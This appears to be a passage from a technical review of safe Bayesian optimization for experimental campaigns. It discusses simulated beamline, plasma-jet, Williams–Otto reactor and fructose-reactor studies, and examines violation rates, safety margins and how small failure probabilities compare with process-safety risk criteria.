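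Still, nobody could have approved 600 steps individually in 15 minutes. The accelerator runs are evidence that a laboratory can stop requiring approval for each experiment while it keeps its interlocks and has someone at the controls.

### Where the 80% reduction came from

Ramos Garces, De Boi and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Tuning of an Isotope Separation Online System Through Safe Bayesian Optimization*, studied a facility at the Belgian Nuclear Research Centre that will make radioactive isotopes, form them into a beam and separate out the impurities. If the beam hits the wall of the beamline, it contaminates the equipment. The facility was not yet operating, so the team tested its algorithm on a computational model.

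The search adjusted eight voltages under four constraints, each requiring the beam to fit through part of the beamline. The difficulty was that the planned instruments can detect only whether the beam arrived, not how much room it had.

SafeOpt works poorly with a yes-or-no reading like this. A beam that clears the wall by a centimetre gives the same result as one that barely clears it, so the data contain no warning until the first beam is lost. Some chemical hazards present the same problem. A relief valve is either open or shut, so a record of runs in which it stayed shut does not show how close it came to opening.

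The team's solution was to supply the missing margin from a second simulation:

1. If the beam arrives, the algorithm records the clearance that the simulation gives for that setting.
2. If the beam is lost, it records a violation.
3. If the beam arrives although the simulation predicted a loss, it records the Gaussian process's own prediction instead.

The team ran each method 50 times, with 80 trials per run and a confidence multiplier of 5.5. The new method had a median of 2 violations per run. Two other versions of safe Bayesian optimization, which learned directly from the yes-or-no results, had medians of 10 and 11.5. The figure of about 80% is the reduction from these medians to 2. It does not compare safe optimization with an operator or with ordinary Bayesian optimization. Stricker and colleagues repeat the figure without mentioning that it came from a simulation.

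The size of this reduction depends heavily on the baseline, because the two other versions started by treating much of the untested range as safe, which left many violations to avoid. The new method is clearly better for this kind of data, and it would save a lot of material in a laboratory where violations only waste samples. But 84% of the new method's runs still included at least one violation, and Ramos Garces and colleagues point out that SafeOpt's guarantee does not cover constraints that jump from safe to unsafe.

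A percentage reduction in violations cannot replace a count of campaigns without any violation. A method that cuts ruptured vessels from ten per campaign to two is still unusable, even though the improvement is great. If all 50 runs had finished without a violation, that would have put the failure rate below about 6% at 95% confidence, but only for the simulated beamline.

Bayesian optimization has also become routine on at least one real separator. *Online Bayesian Optimization for Beam Alignment in the SECAR Recoil Mass Separator*, a 2021 paper on a nuclear astrophysics instrument, reports at least a threefold gain in efficiency over manual tuning. Its conclusion describes the method as fast and precise but makes no claim about safety.

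### A plasma jet with a 45 °C limit

A cold plasma jet blows partly ionized helium, at close to room temperature, onto a surface such as skin. In *Safe Explorative Bayesian Optimization*, Chan, Paulson and Mesbah (2023) wanted to adapt the treatment to individual patients. A controller sets the jet's power and gas flow, and their algorithm, SEBO, tuned five numbers in the controller's model of the patient. The goal was to deliver a set dose of heat quickly without letting the surface exceed 45 °C.

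The same researchers state in a conference abstract, *Towards Personalized Cold Plasma Treatments Using Safe Explorative Bayesian Optimization* (2023), that they compared the methods in simulation, so the test involved no patient and no working jet.

SEBO usually stays inside the safe set. When testing the best setting there would add little information, the algorithm identifies the setting it would choose if the constraints turned out as favourably as the model allows. It then finds the closest certified setting to that target and tests an uncertain point nearby, on the edge of the safe set. HDSafeBO may run the optimistic setting itself, whereas SEBO uses it only to choose a direction.

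In 30 simulated two-minute treatments, SEBO stayed within the limit. A standard safe method appears to have broken it twice, and a method using the optimistic rule broke it several times. Chan and colleagues suggest that a poor choice of confidence multiplier may explain the two violations. The published value works out to about 0.4 standard deviations, so, by the model's estimate, a setting at the edge of the safe set has roughly a one-in-three chance of being unsafe. SEBO's violation-free result comes from a single campaign and could easily be luck.

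Another difficulty is that the team's safety constraint sums the squares of all temperature excesses above 45 °C, so a treatment that peaks at 44 °C scores zero, the same as one that peaks at 30 °C. As with the isotope beam, the safe results contain no warning, although the measured temperatures could have provided one. A chemist should instead give the algorithm the peak temperature, so that it can learn how the margin shrinks.

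The starting data included one setting known to be unsafe, to help the model locate the safety boundary. Chan and colleagues argue that such a point is easy to estimate, because a controller that always uses high power will certainly overheat the surface. For an unfamiliar reaction, a chemist may have no such estimate and no safe way to get one by experiment.

None of these studies optimized a live chemical synthesis. Stricker and colleagues review earlier work that includes a synthesis attaching organic groups to buckminsterfullerene, a ball-shaped carbon molecule, but they describe it as constrained optimization, not safe optimization.

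## The Williams–Otto reactor, where the best operating point lies on the safety limit

The Williams–Otto reactor exists only as a set of equations, but it is at least a test of safe optimization on chemistry. Process engineers use it as a standard benchmark for optimization methods. *Machine Learning Powered Feasible Path Framework with Adaptive Sampling for Black-box Optimization* (2025) still calls it a classical benchmark and uses a version that covers a whole plant. The smaller version, a single stirred tank, is more useful here.

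Two streams, one of pure A and one of pure B, flow into the tank, and the mixture flows out continuously. Three reactions take place inside:

A + B → C

B + C → P + E

C + P → G

P and E are the products, C is an intermediate, and G is a by-product that uses up P. In the version that del Rio Chanona, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020) used in *Real-Time Optimization Meets Bayesian Optimization and Derivative-Free Optimization*, the software chooses the flow of B, between 4 and 7 kg/s, and the temperature, between 70 and 100 °C. It tries to maximize the profit per second:

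1043.38 · X_P · F + 20.92 · X_E · F − 79.23 · F_A − 118.34 · F_B

X_P and X_E are the mass fractions of P and E at the outlet, F_A and F_B are the two feeds, and F is their sum. The outlet may contain at most 12% A and at most 8% G.

A reactor that exceeds these limits makes an impure product, but the limits do not protect against an explosion. Del Rio Chanona and colleagues call them operating constraints. The simulated reactor cannot overheat, because the equations assume that the tank is at exactly the temperature the software sets. Tests on this reactor can therefore measure how often a method crosses a limit, but they provide no evidence about runaway reactions.

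The benchmark usually assumes 2,105 kg of mixture in the tank and a feed of 1.83 kg/s of A. With those values, the best permitted setting is 80.5 °C and 4.39 kg/s of B, which gives a profit of about 76. The outlet then contains 12% A and 8% G, exactly the limit for each. Raising the temperature by one degree with the same feeds would increase the profit by about 4%, but the outlet would contain 8.4% G.

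### Why experiments gather at the edge of the safe set

Most real processes also have their best operating point on a limit. *Surrogate-Based Optimization Techniques for Process Systems Engineering* (2024), a book chapter, even claims that every process in practice runs at the limit of at least one constraint, because competition pushes companies to get the most out of their equipment. A hotter or more concentrated mixture often makes more product per hour, so engineers raise the temperature and concentration until they reach a limit.

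Safe optimization also tends to lead to the safety limit. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) notes that these methods look for the best next experiment inside the safe set. If the most promising settings are outside that set, the best one inside is usually on its edge.

Exploration adds more experiments there, because SafeOpt's potential expanders tend to be near the edge, where a good result is most likely to certify new settings as safe. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, dropped the expander rule and the Lipschitz constant. Their algorithm runs whichever safe experiment should reveal the most about whether some other setting is safe. It also starts at the edge, and moves inside only when an experiment there should reveal more.

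Many of these edge experiments do not help to find the optimum. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) introduced GoOSE, an algorithm that checks safety only for settings relevant to the optimization. It needed fewer experiments than SafeOpt and StageOpt, and the difference was clearer with two variables than with one. This makes sense because a row of 20 safe settings has two ends, whereas a 20-by-20 square has 76 settings along its edge. But when the optimum lies on a safety limit, as in the Williams–Otto reactor, even GoOSE has to finish at that limit.

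The edge is also where the model is most likely to be wrong about safety. With a confidence multiplier of 2, settings there have a predicted safety margin of only two standard deviations (2σ). The model's own estimates imply these risks:

| Predicted margin | Chance that one setting is unsafe | Chance of at least one violation in 20 experiments, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 2σ (edge of the safe set) | 2.3% | 37% |
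| 3σ | 0.13% | 2.7% |
| 4σ | 0.003% | 0.06% |

A laboratory that judged the risk by the average setting in its safe set would badly underestimate it, because the optimizer rarely uses that setting.

### Violations on the simulated reactor

In *ECCBO*, Krishnamoorthy (2024) summarizes a comparison that he and Francis Doyle published in 2023. One of the two methods was ordinary constrained Bayesian optimization, which multiplies each setting's score by its probability of respecting the limits. On this reactor, it frequently chose settings outside the limits. Krishnamoorthy gives no count but describes the plant as operating "far beyond safe limits" until the next update. In his explanation, the software can accurately estimate a setting's probability of being safe only after trying that setting.

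The 2024 chapter does give figures. It compared four methods on the reactor, each in 10 runs of 20 experiments.

| Method | Model of the limits | Experiments within the limits | Average violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained Bayesian optimization | Gaussian process | 90.9% | 0.0085 |
| COBYLA | Linear | 84.3% | 0.0044 |
| COBYQA | Quadratic | 81.8% | 0.0062 |
| CUATRO | Quadratic | 80.1% | 0.0125 |

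Bayesian optimization kept to the limits most often, but it still averaged nearly two violations per run, and its violations were about twice as large as COBYLA's. The chapter's version compares the model's predicted mean with the limit and ignores the uncertainty. By the model's estimate, a setting predicted to lie exactly on the limit has a 50% chance of breaking it. The chapter also describes a stricter version that adds a "backoff" of one standard deviation, which would cut that chance to 16%. It omits the backoff to keep the four methods comparable.

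Del Rio Chanona and colleagues start with a simplified model of the reactor that leaves out the intermediate C, and their algorithm uses Gaussian processes to learn how the real plant differs from that model. Each new setting must also lie in a trust region, a neighbourhood of the current setting that grows when the predictions are good and shrinks when they are not.

In one run that the paper describes in detail, the algorithm went straight to the edge of the permitted region and then along it to the corner where the two limits meet. After each violation, it returned to the previous setting and cut the radius of the trust region by a fifth. Over 30 runs with different measurement errors, it came close to the optimum within 7 to 11 iterations. The paper reports several violations along the way but doesn't say how many. This algorithm also ignores the model's uncertainty about the limits,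 so some violations could be expected when it searched along the edge.

The other method in the 2023 comparison was a safe one. Krishnamoorthy and Doyle (2022) had introduced it in *Safe Bayesian Optimization using Interior-Point Methods*. Interior-point methods are a standard family in numerical optimization that keep a search inside the permitted region by adding a penalty that becomes infinite at the boundary. Here the software runs the setting with the lowest value of

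α(x) − τ · Σᵢ ln ℓᵢ(x)

where α(x) is an acquisition function for which lower is better, ℓᵢ(x) is the lower confidence bound on the safety margin for constraint i, and τ is a small positive number. As a lower bound approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit and the penalty rises without limit. The software therefore never picks a setting whose lower bound is zero or negative. The method needs no Lipschitz constant and works with any acquisition function.

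The search can come very close to the edge, even though the penalty becomes infinite there. Suppose α gets worse by s for each extra kelvin of the lower bound ℓ. The total, s · ℓ − τ · ln ℓ, is then lowest at ℓ = τ/s. With τ = 0.001, the value in the paper's illustrative example, and s = 0.5, the software picks a setting whose lower bound is 0.002 K. The penalty adds almost no margin, so safety depends on the confidence interval.

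The safety theorem therefore needs the same kind of intervals as SafeOpt's, with a multiplier that includes a bound on the RKHS norm. The result that gives this multiplier covers one function at a time, so with two limits and a δ of 1% for each, the chance of a violation could be as high as 2%.

According to Krishnamoorthy, the interior-point method avoided unsafe settings on the Williams–Otto reactor, but each limit needed its own carefully calibrated Gaussian process.

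The 2022 paper tested the method on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, whose blood glucose had to stay above 70 mg/dL after a meal. Zero insulin is an obvious safe seed for that limit. The reactor has no equivalent, because running it colder can also violate a limit. At 70 °C with the same feeds, less A would react, leaving about 15% in the outlet, well over the limit. The other limit rules out settings that are too hot, so the seed has to lie between the two extremes.

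The two limits are also a problem for older algorithms. Lee and del Rio Chanona (2025, *Safe Bayesian Optimization in Process System Engineering*) tested four safe methods on this reactor, including SafeOpt and GoOSE. They report that these two cannot handle more than one safety constraint, although for SafeOpt this is true only of the 2015 version.

A laboratory may not want a safe method for limits like these, where a violation may only mean an hour of impure product. Lu and Paulson (2023) allowed violations in *No-Regret Constrained Bayesian Optimization of Noisy and Expensive Hybrid Models* so that their search would not get stuck at a suboptimal setting. They tested the method on a simulated reactor and other problems.

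### ECCBO and control at a setpoint

Krishnamoorthy's own proposal, ECCBO (Bayesian optimization with embedded constraint control), uses two ordinary feedback controllers, rather than the statistical model, to handle the limits. One controller adjusts the temperature to hold G at a setpoint, and the other adjusts the flow of B to hold A at a setpoint. Bayesian optimization chooses only the setpoints, from 7 to 8% for G and from 7 to 12% for A, so it can explore freely without setting a target outside the limits.

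The safety proof takes two steps:

1. Every setpoint that the optimizer can choose is within the limits.
2. The controllers eventually bring A and G to their setpoints, so the reactor settles within the limits.

The total violation is then zero for any acquisition function, with no assumption about the Gaussian process. But the second step is itself an assumption, which the paper calls "perfect control". The theorem also covers only violations at steady state, after the reactor has settled.

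In the paper's simulation, the flow of A started at 1 kg/s, jumped to 1.9 kg/s after 10 hours and returned to 1 kg/s after 25 hours. At the lower flow, the best setpoint for A was below its 12% limit. At the higher flow, the best setpoint was the limit itself, and the optimizer found it without choosing a forbidden setpoint. When the flow fell again, the model already had data for those conditions, so the optimizer reached the best setpoint in one step. But at the 10-hour jump, A exceeded the limit for a while before the controllers brought it back. Mixing in a large storage tank may even out a short excess of A, but exceeding a pressure limit even briefly can burst a vessel.

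Measurement speed is another difficulty. The simulated controllers received a new composition measurement every second, much faster than a chromatograph could supply one. ECCBO is better suited to temperature and pressure, which instruments can measure continuously. It cannot control something a chemist learns only at the end of a batch, such as the purity of a crystallized product. Krishnamoorthy says the result does not apply to problems where such controllers cannot be used.

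A biased sensor would also cause a lasting violation. If the analyser reads G 0.2 percentage points too low and the setpoint is 8%, the controller holds the true value at 8.2% for as long as the reactor runs.

ECCBO therefore removes the smoothness condition but depends much more heavily on the equipment. This is probably a good exchange for a laboratory, because an engineer can deliberately disturb a controller, using harmless materials, and measure how far it overshoots, while no comparable test exists for an RKHS norm. People would approve the setpoint ranges and the controllers before the campaign and would not need to approve each setpoint.

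### How an optimizer selects the model's mistakes

With a multiplier of 2, the model will wrongly classify a single borderline setting as safe 2.3% of the time. This figure understates the risk when an optimizer chooses among many such settings.

Suppose 100 settings lie exactly at the limit or just beyond it, so that certifying any of them is a mistake. The model has a 2.3% chance of certifying each one, which is the chance that its estimate errs by more than two standard deviations on the optimistic side. If the errors are independent, the chance that the model certifies none of them is 0.977¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. It therefore has about a 90% chance of certifying at least one, and on average it certifies two or three.

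The optimizer then looks for the most profitable certified setting. In the Williams–Otto reactor, profit rises towards the limits, so a wrongly certified setting will often look better than any correctly certified one. If it always does, the next experiment will use a wrongly certified setting about 90% of the time, even though the optimizer is working correctly and the model classifies about 97.7% of the borderline settings correctly.

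Independent errors are the worst case here. Neighbouring settings share most of their data, so a Gaussian process tends to be wrong about them together. If the 100 settings formed 10 groups, each with a single shared error, the chance of at least one mistake would fall to about 21%. But with each mistake the optimizer would certify 10 unsafe settings at once, and it could run several of them in a row.

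A bound that holds for all settings at once solves the problem. If every interval contains the true value, every certified setting is safe, however the optimizer chooses among them. Bottero and colleagues define their safe set with such a bound, as do Krishnamoorthy and Doyle. A pointwise bound is much weaker because it covers only a setting picked in advance, without looking at the estimates, and an optimizer uses the estimates to pick settings. The multiplier of 2 that most programmers use gives at best a pointwise bound.

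Covering many settings at once need not by itself raise the multiplier very much. Keeping the chance of any mistake among 100 independent settings at 2.3% means allowing each setting a chance of only 0.023%, which takes a multiplier of about 3.5. For 10,000 settings the multiplier is about 4.6. These figures assume that the model describes the errors correctly. The valid formulas give much larger multipliers mainly because they must also cover functions that are unlikely under the model.

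The selection effect also means that testing a model on random settings may understate the risk of letting the optimizer run unsupervised. A chemist who finds that the model classified 49 of 50 random settings correctly has measured its pointwise error rate. The relevant figure is the share of violations among the experiments the optimizer chooses, which may be many times higher.

### What a fixed margin costs

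The simplest remedy is to give the software a stricter limit than the real one, as the team at the Swiss proton accelerator did when it kept every reading 10% below its limit. For the Williams–Otto reactor, we can calculate from the equations how much performance such a margin sacrifices. The smaller margin in the table is 0.15 percentage points, three times the standard deviation of the measurement noise that del Rio Chanona and colleagues assumed.

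| Margin | Limits on A and G | Best setting | Profit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% and 8% | 80.5 °C, 4.39 kg/s of B | 76 |
| 0.15 percentage points | 11.85% and 7.85% | 80.5 °C, 4.45 kg/s of B | 74 |
| 10% of each limit | 10.8% and 7.2% | 81.4 °C, 4.85 kg/s of B | 64 |

The small margin reduces profit by about 2% and the large one by about 16%. With the 10% margin, the reactor makes about 6% more P but uses 10% more B, which is expensive. In other reactions, the margin would reduce yield instead. In the earlier thermal example, the safety margin shrinks by 1.2 K for each degree the bath is warmed, so keeping 5 K in reserve requires running about 4 degrees cooler. If yield rises by one percentage point per degree, the reserve lowers yield by about 4 points.

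The best allowed setting now lies on the stricter limit, so the experiments gather there, and the optimizer again favors settings where the model is mistaken. But a small mistake no longer breaks the real limit. In the example with 100 settings, a margin of one standard deviation of the model lowers the chance of certifying at least one of them from 90% to 13%, and a margin of two lowers it to 0.3%.

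This protection depends on the model estimating the size of its errors correctly. If the true errors are twice as large as it estimates, a multiplier of 2 plus a margin of two standard deviations gives four estimated standard deviations but only two true ones, and the chance of at least one mistake goes back up to 90%.

One way to reduce this dependence is to stop assuming that errors follow a bell curve. *Safe Real-Time Optimization using Multi-Fidelity Gaussian Processes* (2021) combines one Gaussian process for a known process model with another for the real system. Stricker and colleagues report that it sets its safety margin with the Chebyshev–Cantelli inequality. For any distribution with standard deviation σ, this inequality limits the chance of an error larger than kσ in one direction to 1/(1 + k²). Limiting that chance to 2.3% requires a k of about 6.6, compared with 2 for a bell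 curve. The method also uses a trust region, and on a simulated photobioreactor it violated fewer constraints than versions that relied on average predictions or had no trust region. The inequality still needs the right value of σ, so the margin can be too small if the model is overconfident.

Unlike the protection from a larger multiplier, the protection from a fixed margin in physical units does not shrink as results accumulate and σ falls. If σ falls to 0.1 K, a multiplier of 3 keeps the search only 0.3 K from the limit, which is less than the error of many thermometers. A fixed margin of 5 K would still cover a thermometer that reads 4 K too low.

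Someone who knows the sensors and how the process can drift has to set the size of that margin, because the optimizer's data will make it look unnecessary. In a campaign with a 10% margin, every reading may stay well inside the real limits, and removing the margin would raise the profit by 19%. The person who approves the limits should therefore record what the margin is for, so that nobody later removes it just to increase profit.

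## The fructose reactor study and guarantees that allow a set rate of violations

A fixed margin protects a laboratory only if someone chooses its size correctly before the campaign. The software can instead adjust the margin during the campaign, based on how often its experiments have broken the limit. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) introduces an algorithm that does this, called SAFE-BOCP. It drops SafeOpt's assumptions about the constraint function, so the user doesn't have to supply an RKHS norm or a Lipschitz constant. The tradeoff is a weaker guarantee, under which some experiments may break the limit but their share of the campaign stays at or below a rate α that the user chooses, such as 10%.

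### How the margin changes after each experiment

Conformal prediction methods correct a model's uncertainty estimates based on how often they have been wrong. The online form updates the correction after every result. SAFE-BOCP uses this form to set the confidence multiplier, which SafeOpt calculates without using past violations.

The algorithm keeps a running score s and repeats four steps:

1. It runs an experiment and records v = 1 if the result broke the limit, or v = 0 if it did not.
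2. It adds η · (v − a) to the score. The user chooses η, which sets how strongly the score reacts, and a is an internal target somewhat below α.
3. It converts the score into a multiplier, β = Φ⁻¹((1 + s)/2), where Φ⁻¹ reverses the bell-curve function Φ. Scores below 0 count as 0, and scores above 1 count as 1.
4. It recalculates the safe set with the new multiplier and picks the next experiment in the same way as SafeOpt.

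A violation therefore widens the margin, and each safe experiment narrows it. If the score is 1 or more, the multiplier is infinite and the safe set contains only the seed.

Suppose a campaign has 50 experiments, α is 10%, η is 2 and the score starts at 0. The paper's formula then gives a = 7.1%. A violation adds 1.86 to the score, and a safe experiment subtracts 0.14. If the first experiment breaks the limit and the later ones are safe, the margin changes as follows.

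| Stage | Score | Multiplier | Risk at the edge of the safe set, by the model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| After the violation | 1.86 | Infinite | Seed only |
| 7 safe experiments later | 0.86 | 1.47 | 7% |
| 8 safe experiments later | 0.71 | 1.07 | 14% |
| 10 safe experiments later | 0.43 | 0.57 | 29% |
| 13 safe experiments later | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The proof relies on the seed being safe. Whenever the score reaches 1, the software can run only the seed, so the score has to fall. This limits the score and therefore the number of violations, which cannot exceed 5 in this example. The proof does not assume smoothness, and the limit would hold even if the reagent lot changed halfway through the campaign, as long as the seed stayed safe. SafeOpt, by contrast, could go on using certificates from the old lot.

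However, the limit applies to the average over the campaign and gives little assurance about any one experiment. The score can fall below zero, so a run of safe experiments leaves room for later violations. After 14 safe experiments at the start, the search would return to the seed only after two violations in a row. The average also includes repeats of the seed. In the table, the seven experiments after the violation all use the seed, which lowers the violation rate, but the chemist learns very little from them.

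Zhang and colleagues state their theorem for any allowed violation rate α above zero, but their proof works only if α times the number of experiments is greater than 1. In a campaign of 50 experiments, α must therefore be above 2%. A laboratory that uses this guarantee must be prepared to accept at least one violation.

### Noisy readings

The version described so far assumes that the measurement shows for certain whether an experiment broke the limit. With a noisy sensor, an unsafe experiment can look safe. The second version of SAFE-BOCP therefore counts an experiment as a violation unless its measured safety margin reaches a back-off ω. The software sets ω so that the chance of a single reading being too optimistic by ω or more is at most

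1 − (1 − δ)^(1/T)

where T is the number of experiments. The guarantee now has two parts: with probability at least 1 − δ, the violation rate is at most α. In the remaining cases, it sets no limit on the rate.

For 50 experiments and a δ of 10%, the formula gives 0.21%. If the noise follows a bell curve, ω is then 2.9 standard deviations. With 2 K of noise in the peak temperature, an experiment would need a measured margin of 5.7 K to count as safe. A seed with a true margin of 5 K would usually count as a violation, and the search might never move beyond it.

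Zhang and colleagues' guarantee, which they call assumption-free, assumes nothing about the shape of the constraint function, but it does require a safe seed. The noisy version also requires independent errors and a known upper bound on how often large errors occur. The paper shows how to estimate that bound from noise samples, but in the example above, 95% confidence in the estimate would take more than 330,000 samples, so a laboratory would probably assume that the errors follow a bell curve. A thermometer that always reads 5 K too low would still hide violations unless the user's bound allowed for that error.

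### The simulated fructose reactor

Acid turns fructose into 5-hydroxymethylfurfural (HMF) by removing water. Zhang and colleagues simulated this reaction in a tube reactor. A public code page, *PFR model*, describes what appears to be the same simulator, with hydrochloric acid as the catalyst. Their optimization software had 50 experiments to find the highest yield, choosing temperatures between 140 and 200 °C and pH values between 0 and 1.

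An experiment counted as unsafe if its selectivity was lower than its yield. This limit concerns quality, and breaking it would not endanger anyone. Chemists usually define selectivity as the share of the reacted material that becomes the desired product. If 80% of the fructose reacts and 75% of that becomes HMF, the selectivity is 75% and the yield is 60%. With these definitions, yield can never exceed selectivity, so no experiment could count as unsafe. The paper refers to another article for its definitions, and it is unclear what a violation would mean in a real reactor.

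SAFE-BOCP kept its guarantee at every noise level tested. SafeOpt, which requires an assumed norm bound, here set to 3, kept its guarantee only when the noise was large. The paper plots these results without giving numbers in the text, but it does give numbers for a similar test on artificial functions. In that test, when the model's length scale was three times too long, SafeOpt met its target only once the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.32, a third of the safety margin at the seed.

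It may seem odd that noise makes SafeOpt safer. The version in this study uses the multiplier

β = B + 4σ · √(γ + 1 − ln δ)

where B is the norm bound, σ is the standard deviation of the noise and γ is the maximum information gain. More noise means a larger multiplier and also a less certain model, and both keep the search closer to its seed. If B or the kernel is wrong, a laboratory that buys a more accurate sensor could therefore end up with more violations.

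The noisy artificial tests used different failure criteria for the two algorithms. A single unsafe experiment counted as a failure for SafeOpt, whereas SAFE-BOCP failed only if more than 10% of its experiments were unsafe. The fructose test followed the same pattern, so it shows which algorithm met its own guarantee but not which one caused fewer violations.

The noiseless tests on artificial functions show the actual violation rates. With the wrong length scale, over 30% of SafeOpt's experiments up to round 25 were unsafe, and SafeOpt had reached 94.5% of the best possible value by then. SAFE-BOCP stayed within its 30% allowance and reached 97.5% by round 20. In another test, with the correct kernel, a sufficient norm bound and only 20 rounds, SafeOpt reached about 83% with no violations, and SAFE-BOCP reached 84.5% with an allowance of two violations. A laboratory may therefore gain little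 by tolerating violations when SafeOpt's assumptions are true.

Zhang and colleagues did not test their algorithm on physical equipment, but a real trial would be feasible. *Ultrafast flow chemistry for the acid-catalyzed conversion of fructose* describes the reaction in a flow reactor with residence times of 1 to 120 seconds and reports an optimal HMF yield of 54% in water.

### Failures that a laboratory can afford to repeat

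This kind of guarantee suits failures that cause about the same loss each time and leave the equipment usable. A spoiled sample wastes some reagent and a few hours. A clogged line needs cleaning but does no further harm if a relief valve handles the pressure. An α of 10% allows up to five clogged lines in 50 experiments. Earlier algorithms also allowed violations up to a limit, but according to Zhang and colleagues, they did not formally guarantee staying within it.

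A fire is different because the method learns from violations. If the model is wrong at the start, the margin widens only after an experiment has broken the limit, and the guarantee doesn't limit how large that first violation can be. The score also counts all violations equally, so in the example above, a peak temperature 1 K over the limit and a ruptured vessel both add 1.86.

A chemist could try to avoid this by setting the limit far below the dangerous temperature. If a mixture catches fire at 130 °C, the software could count anything above 90 °C as a violation, so most violations would be harmless warnings. This works only if the first violation is small. To know that a search cannot jump from 85 to 130 °C in one step, the chemist needs to know how much the temperature can change between settings, and SAFE-BOCP was designed to avoid assuming that.

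*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen, 2026) extended the method to limits defined by comparison with an established procedure. For example, a chemist might require that a new recipe produce no more impurity than the standard recipe would have produced under the same conditions. The software estimates the standard recipe's result from earlier data instead of running it each time, and that estimate has its own error rate. If the total violation rate must stay below 5% and the estimate fails 1% of the time, that leaves about 4% for errors in the search itself. Four such estimates would leave about 1%.

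In tests on the same kind of fructose simulator, this method also kept violations below its target rate. But Avery and colleagues warn that controlling the violation rate alone is not enough for most high-risk applications, such as medicine.

### What a 1% failure probability adds up to

SafeOpt aims for no violations at all, so it may seem better suited to fires. But its δ covers only one campaign, and a laboratory runs many. If each of 100 independent campaigns has a 1% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one is

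1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

The true figure may be lower than 63%, because δ is an upper limit, or higher if each constraint has its own δ. For a related method, *Optimal Parameter Adaptation for Safety-Critical Control via Safe Barrier Bayesian Optimization* (2025) gives a probability of (1 − δ)^q that a proposed setting satisfies all q constraints. If the same formula applied to whole campaigns with four constraints, the 63% would rise to 98%.

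The obvious remedy is a smaller δ, which widens the margin only slightly because δ appears in the formula only through its logarithm, inside a square root. Suppose B is 3, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and γ is 20. Reducing δ from 1% to one in a million cuts the stated risk by a factor of 10,000 but raises the multiplier only from 5.02 to 5.36, which widens the margin by 7%.

Such a low number is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examined this problem for global catastrophes. If X is the accident and A means that the argument for its low probability is sound, then

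P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

A safety report normally gives only P(X | A), the chance of an accident if the argument is sound. Suppose the reported chance is one in a billion, the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a one in 1,000 chance of an accident. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

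For SafeOpt, A means that the norm bound, the kernel and the noise assumptions are all correct. Suppose there is a 5% chance that one of them is wrong, and a campaign with a wrong assumption has a 30% chance of a violation, which is close to the rate for the worst function when the Aachen group used a multiplier of 2. False assumptions then add 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points, to the risk of each campaign.

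| Stated δ | Multiplier | Chance of a violation in 100 campaigns, if the assumptions are true | Total risk per campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.02 | 63% | 2.45% |
| 0.1% | 5.11 | 9.5% | 1.60% |
| 0.01% | 5.20 | 1.0% | 1.51% |
| One in a million | 5.36 | 0.01% | 1.50% |

The wider margin might also lower the 30% slightly, which the table ignores. Apart from that, almost all the benefit comes from the first reduction, from 1% to 0.1%, and further reductions hardly change the laboratory's actual risk.

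Ord and colleagues argue that doubt about a risk estimate close to zero mostly pushes the risk up, because the estimate has almost no room to fall. This holds even if mistaken assumptions could just as well make the process safer than stated. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies similar reasoning to a physicist's remark that the chance of a black-hole disaster at a particle collider was below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of an error in that estimate is much larger.

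The 5% in the example is a guess, but it may not be pessimistic. Ord and colleagues point out that a risk estimate can fail because of an inadequate theory, an inadequate model, or a mistake in the calculation. Calculation mistakes are easy to overlook. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Similarly, if a chemist enters a Lipschitz constant of 2 K per degree into software that expects the change per 10 degrees, the value is ten times too small.

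False assumptions also cause failures in many campaigns at once. If 100 campaigns study the same reaction with the same B, then B is either right for all of them or wrong for all of them. With a very small δ, there would be about a 95% chance of no violations and a 5% chance of about 30 violations. A long record of safe campaigns on one reaction is therefore weak evidence for using the same B on another reaction.

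### How process safety accounts for severity

Neither α nor δ depends on what happens after a violation. Process safety engineers, however, usually define risk as the frequency of an accident multiplied by the severity of its consequences, as Baybutt explains in *Understanding Risk Tolerance Criteria*.

In its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), told its inspectors how to judge risks at major chemical sites. The guidance divides these risks into three bands. Operators must reduce an intolerable risk almost regardless of cost. In the middle band, they must adopt any reasonable safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Broadly acceptable risks need only established good practice. For accidents that could kill several people, the tolerated frequency falls in proportion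 to the number of deaths, so accidents that kill at least ten people may happen only a tenth as often as accidents that kill at least one.

The risk consultancy Risktec lists limits that hazardous industries generally use for an individual's risk of death. The highest tolerable risk is 1 in 1,000 per year for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. For both, a risk of 1 in a million per year is broadly acceptable.

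With these limits, a laboratory can judge whether a δ is low enough for a particular hazard. Suppose it runs 20 campaigns a year, and any violation would kill the operator. To keep the operator's risk within 1 in 1,000 per year, each campaign may have at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of a violation. In the example above, SafeOpt's formula would set the chance at that level with a multiplier of 5.22. But because the assumptions may be false, the real risk would stay at about 1.5% per campaign, 300 times the limit. The laboratory could meet the limit only if the assumptions were wrong in fewer than 1 in 6,000 campaigns, which no laboratory could establish by experiment.

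If a violation only spoils a sample, the same 1.5% hardly matters to a laboratory that already accepts violations in 10% of its experiments.

For dangerous reactions, more protection has to come from something that does not share SafeOpt's assumptions. Similarly, Ord and colleagues point out that a second, independent argument reduces the chance that both are wrong. HSE also expected sites to have good-practice controls whatever their risk estimates, so a laboratory with a low δ would still have been expected to fit a temperature cut-out.

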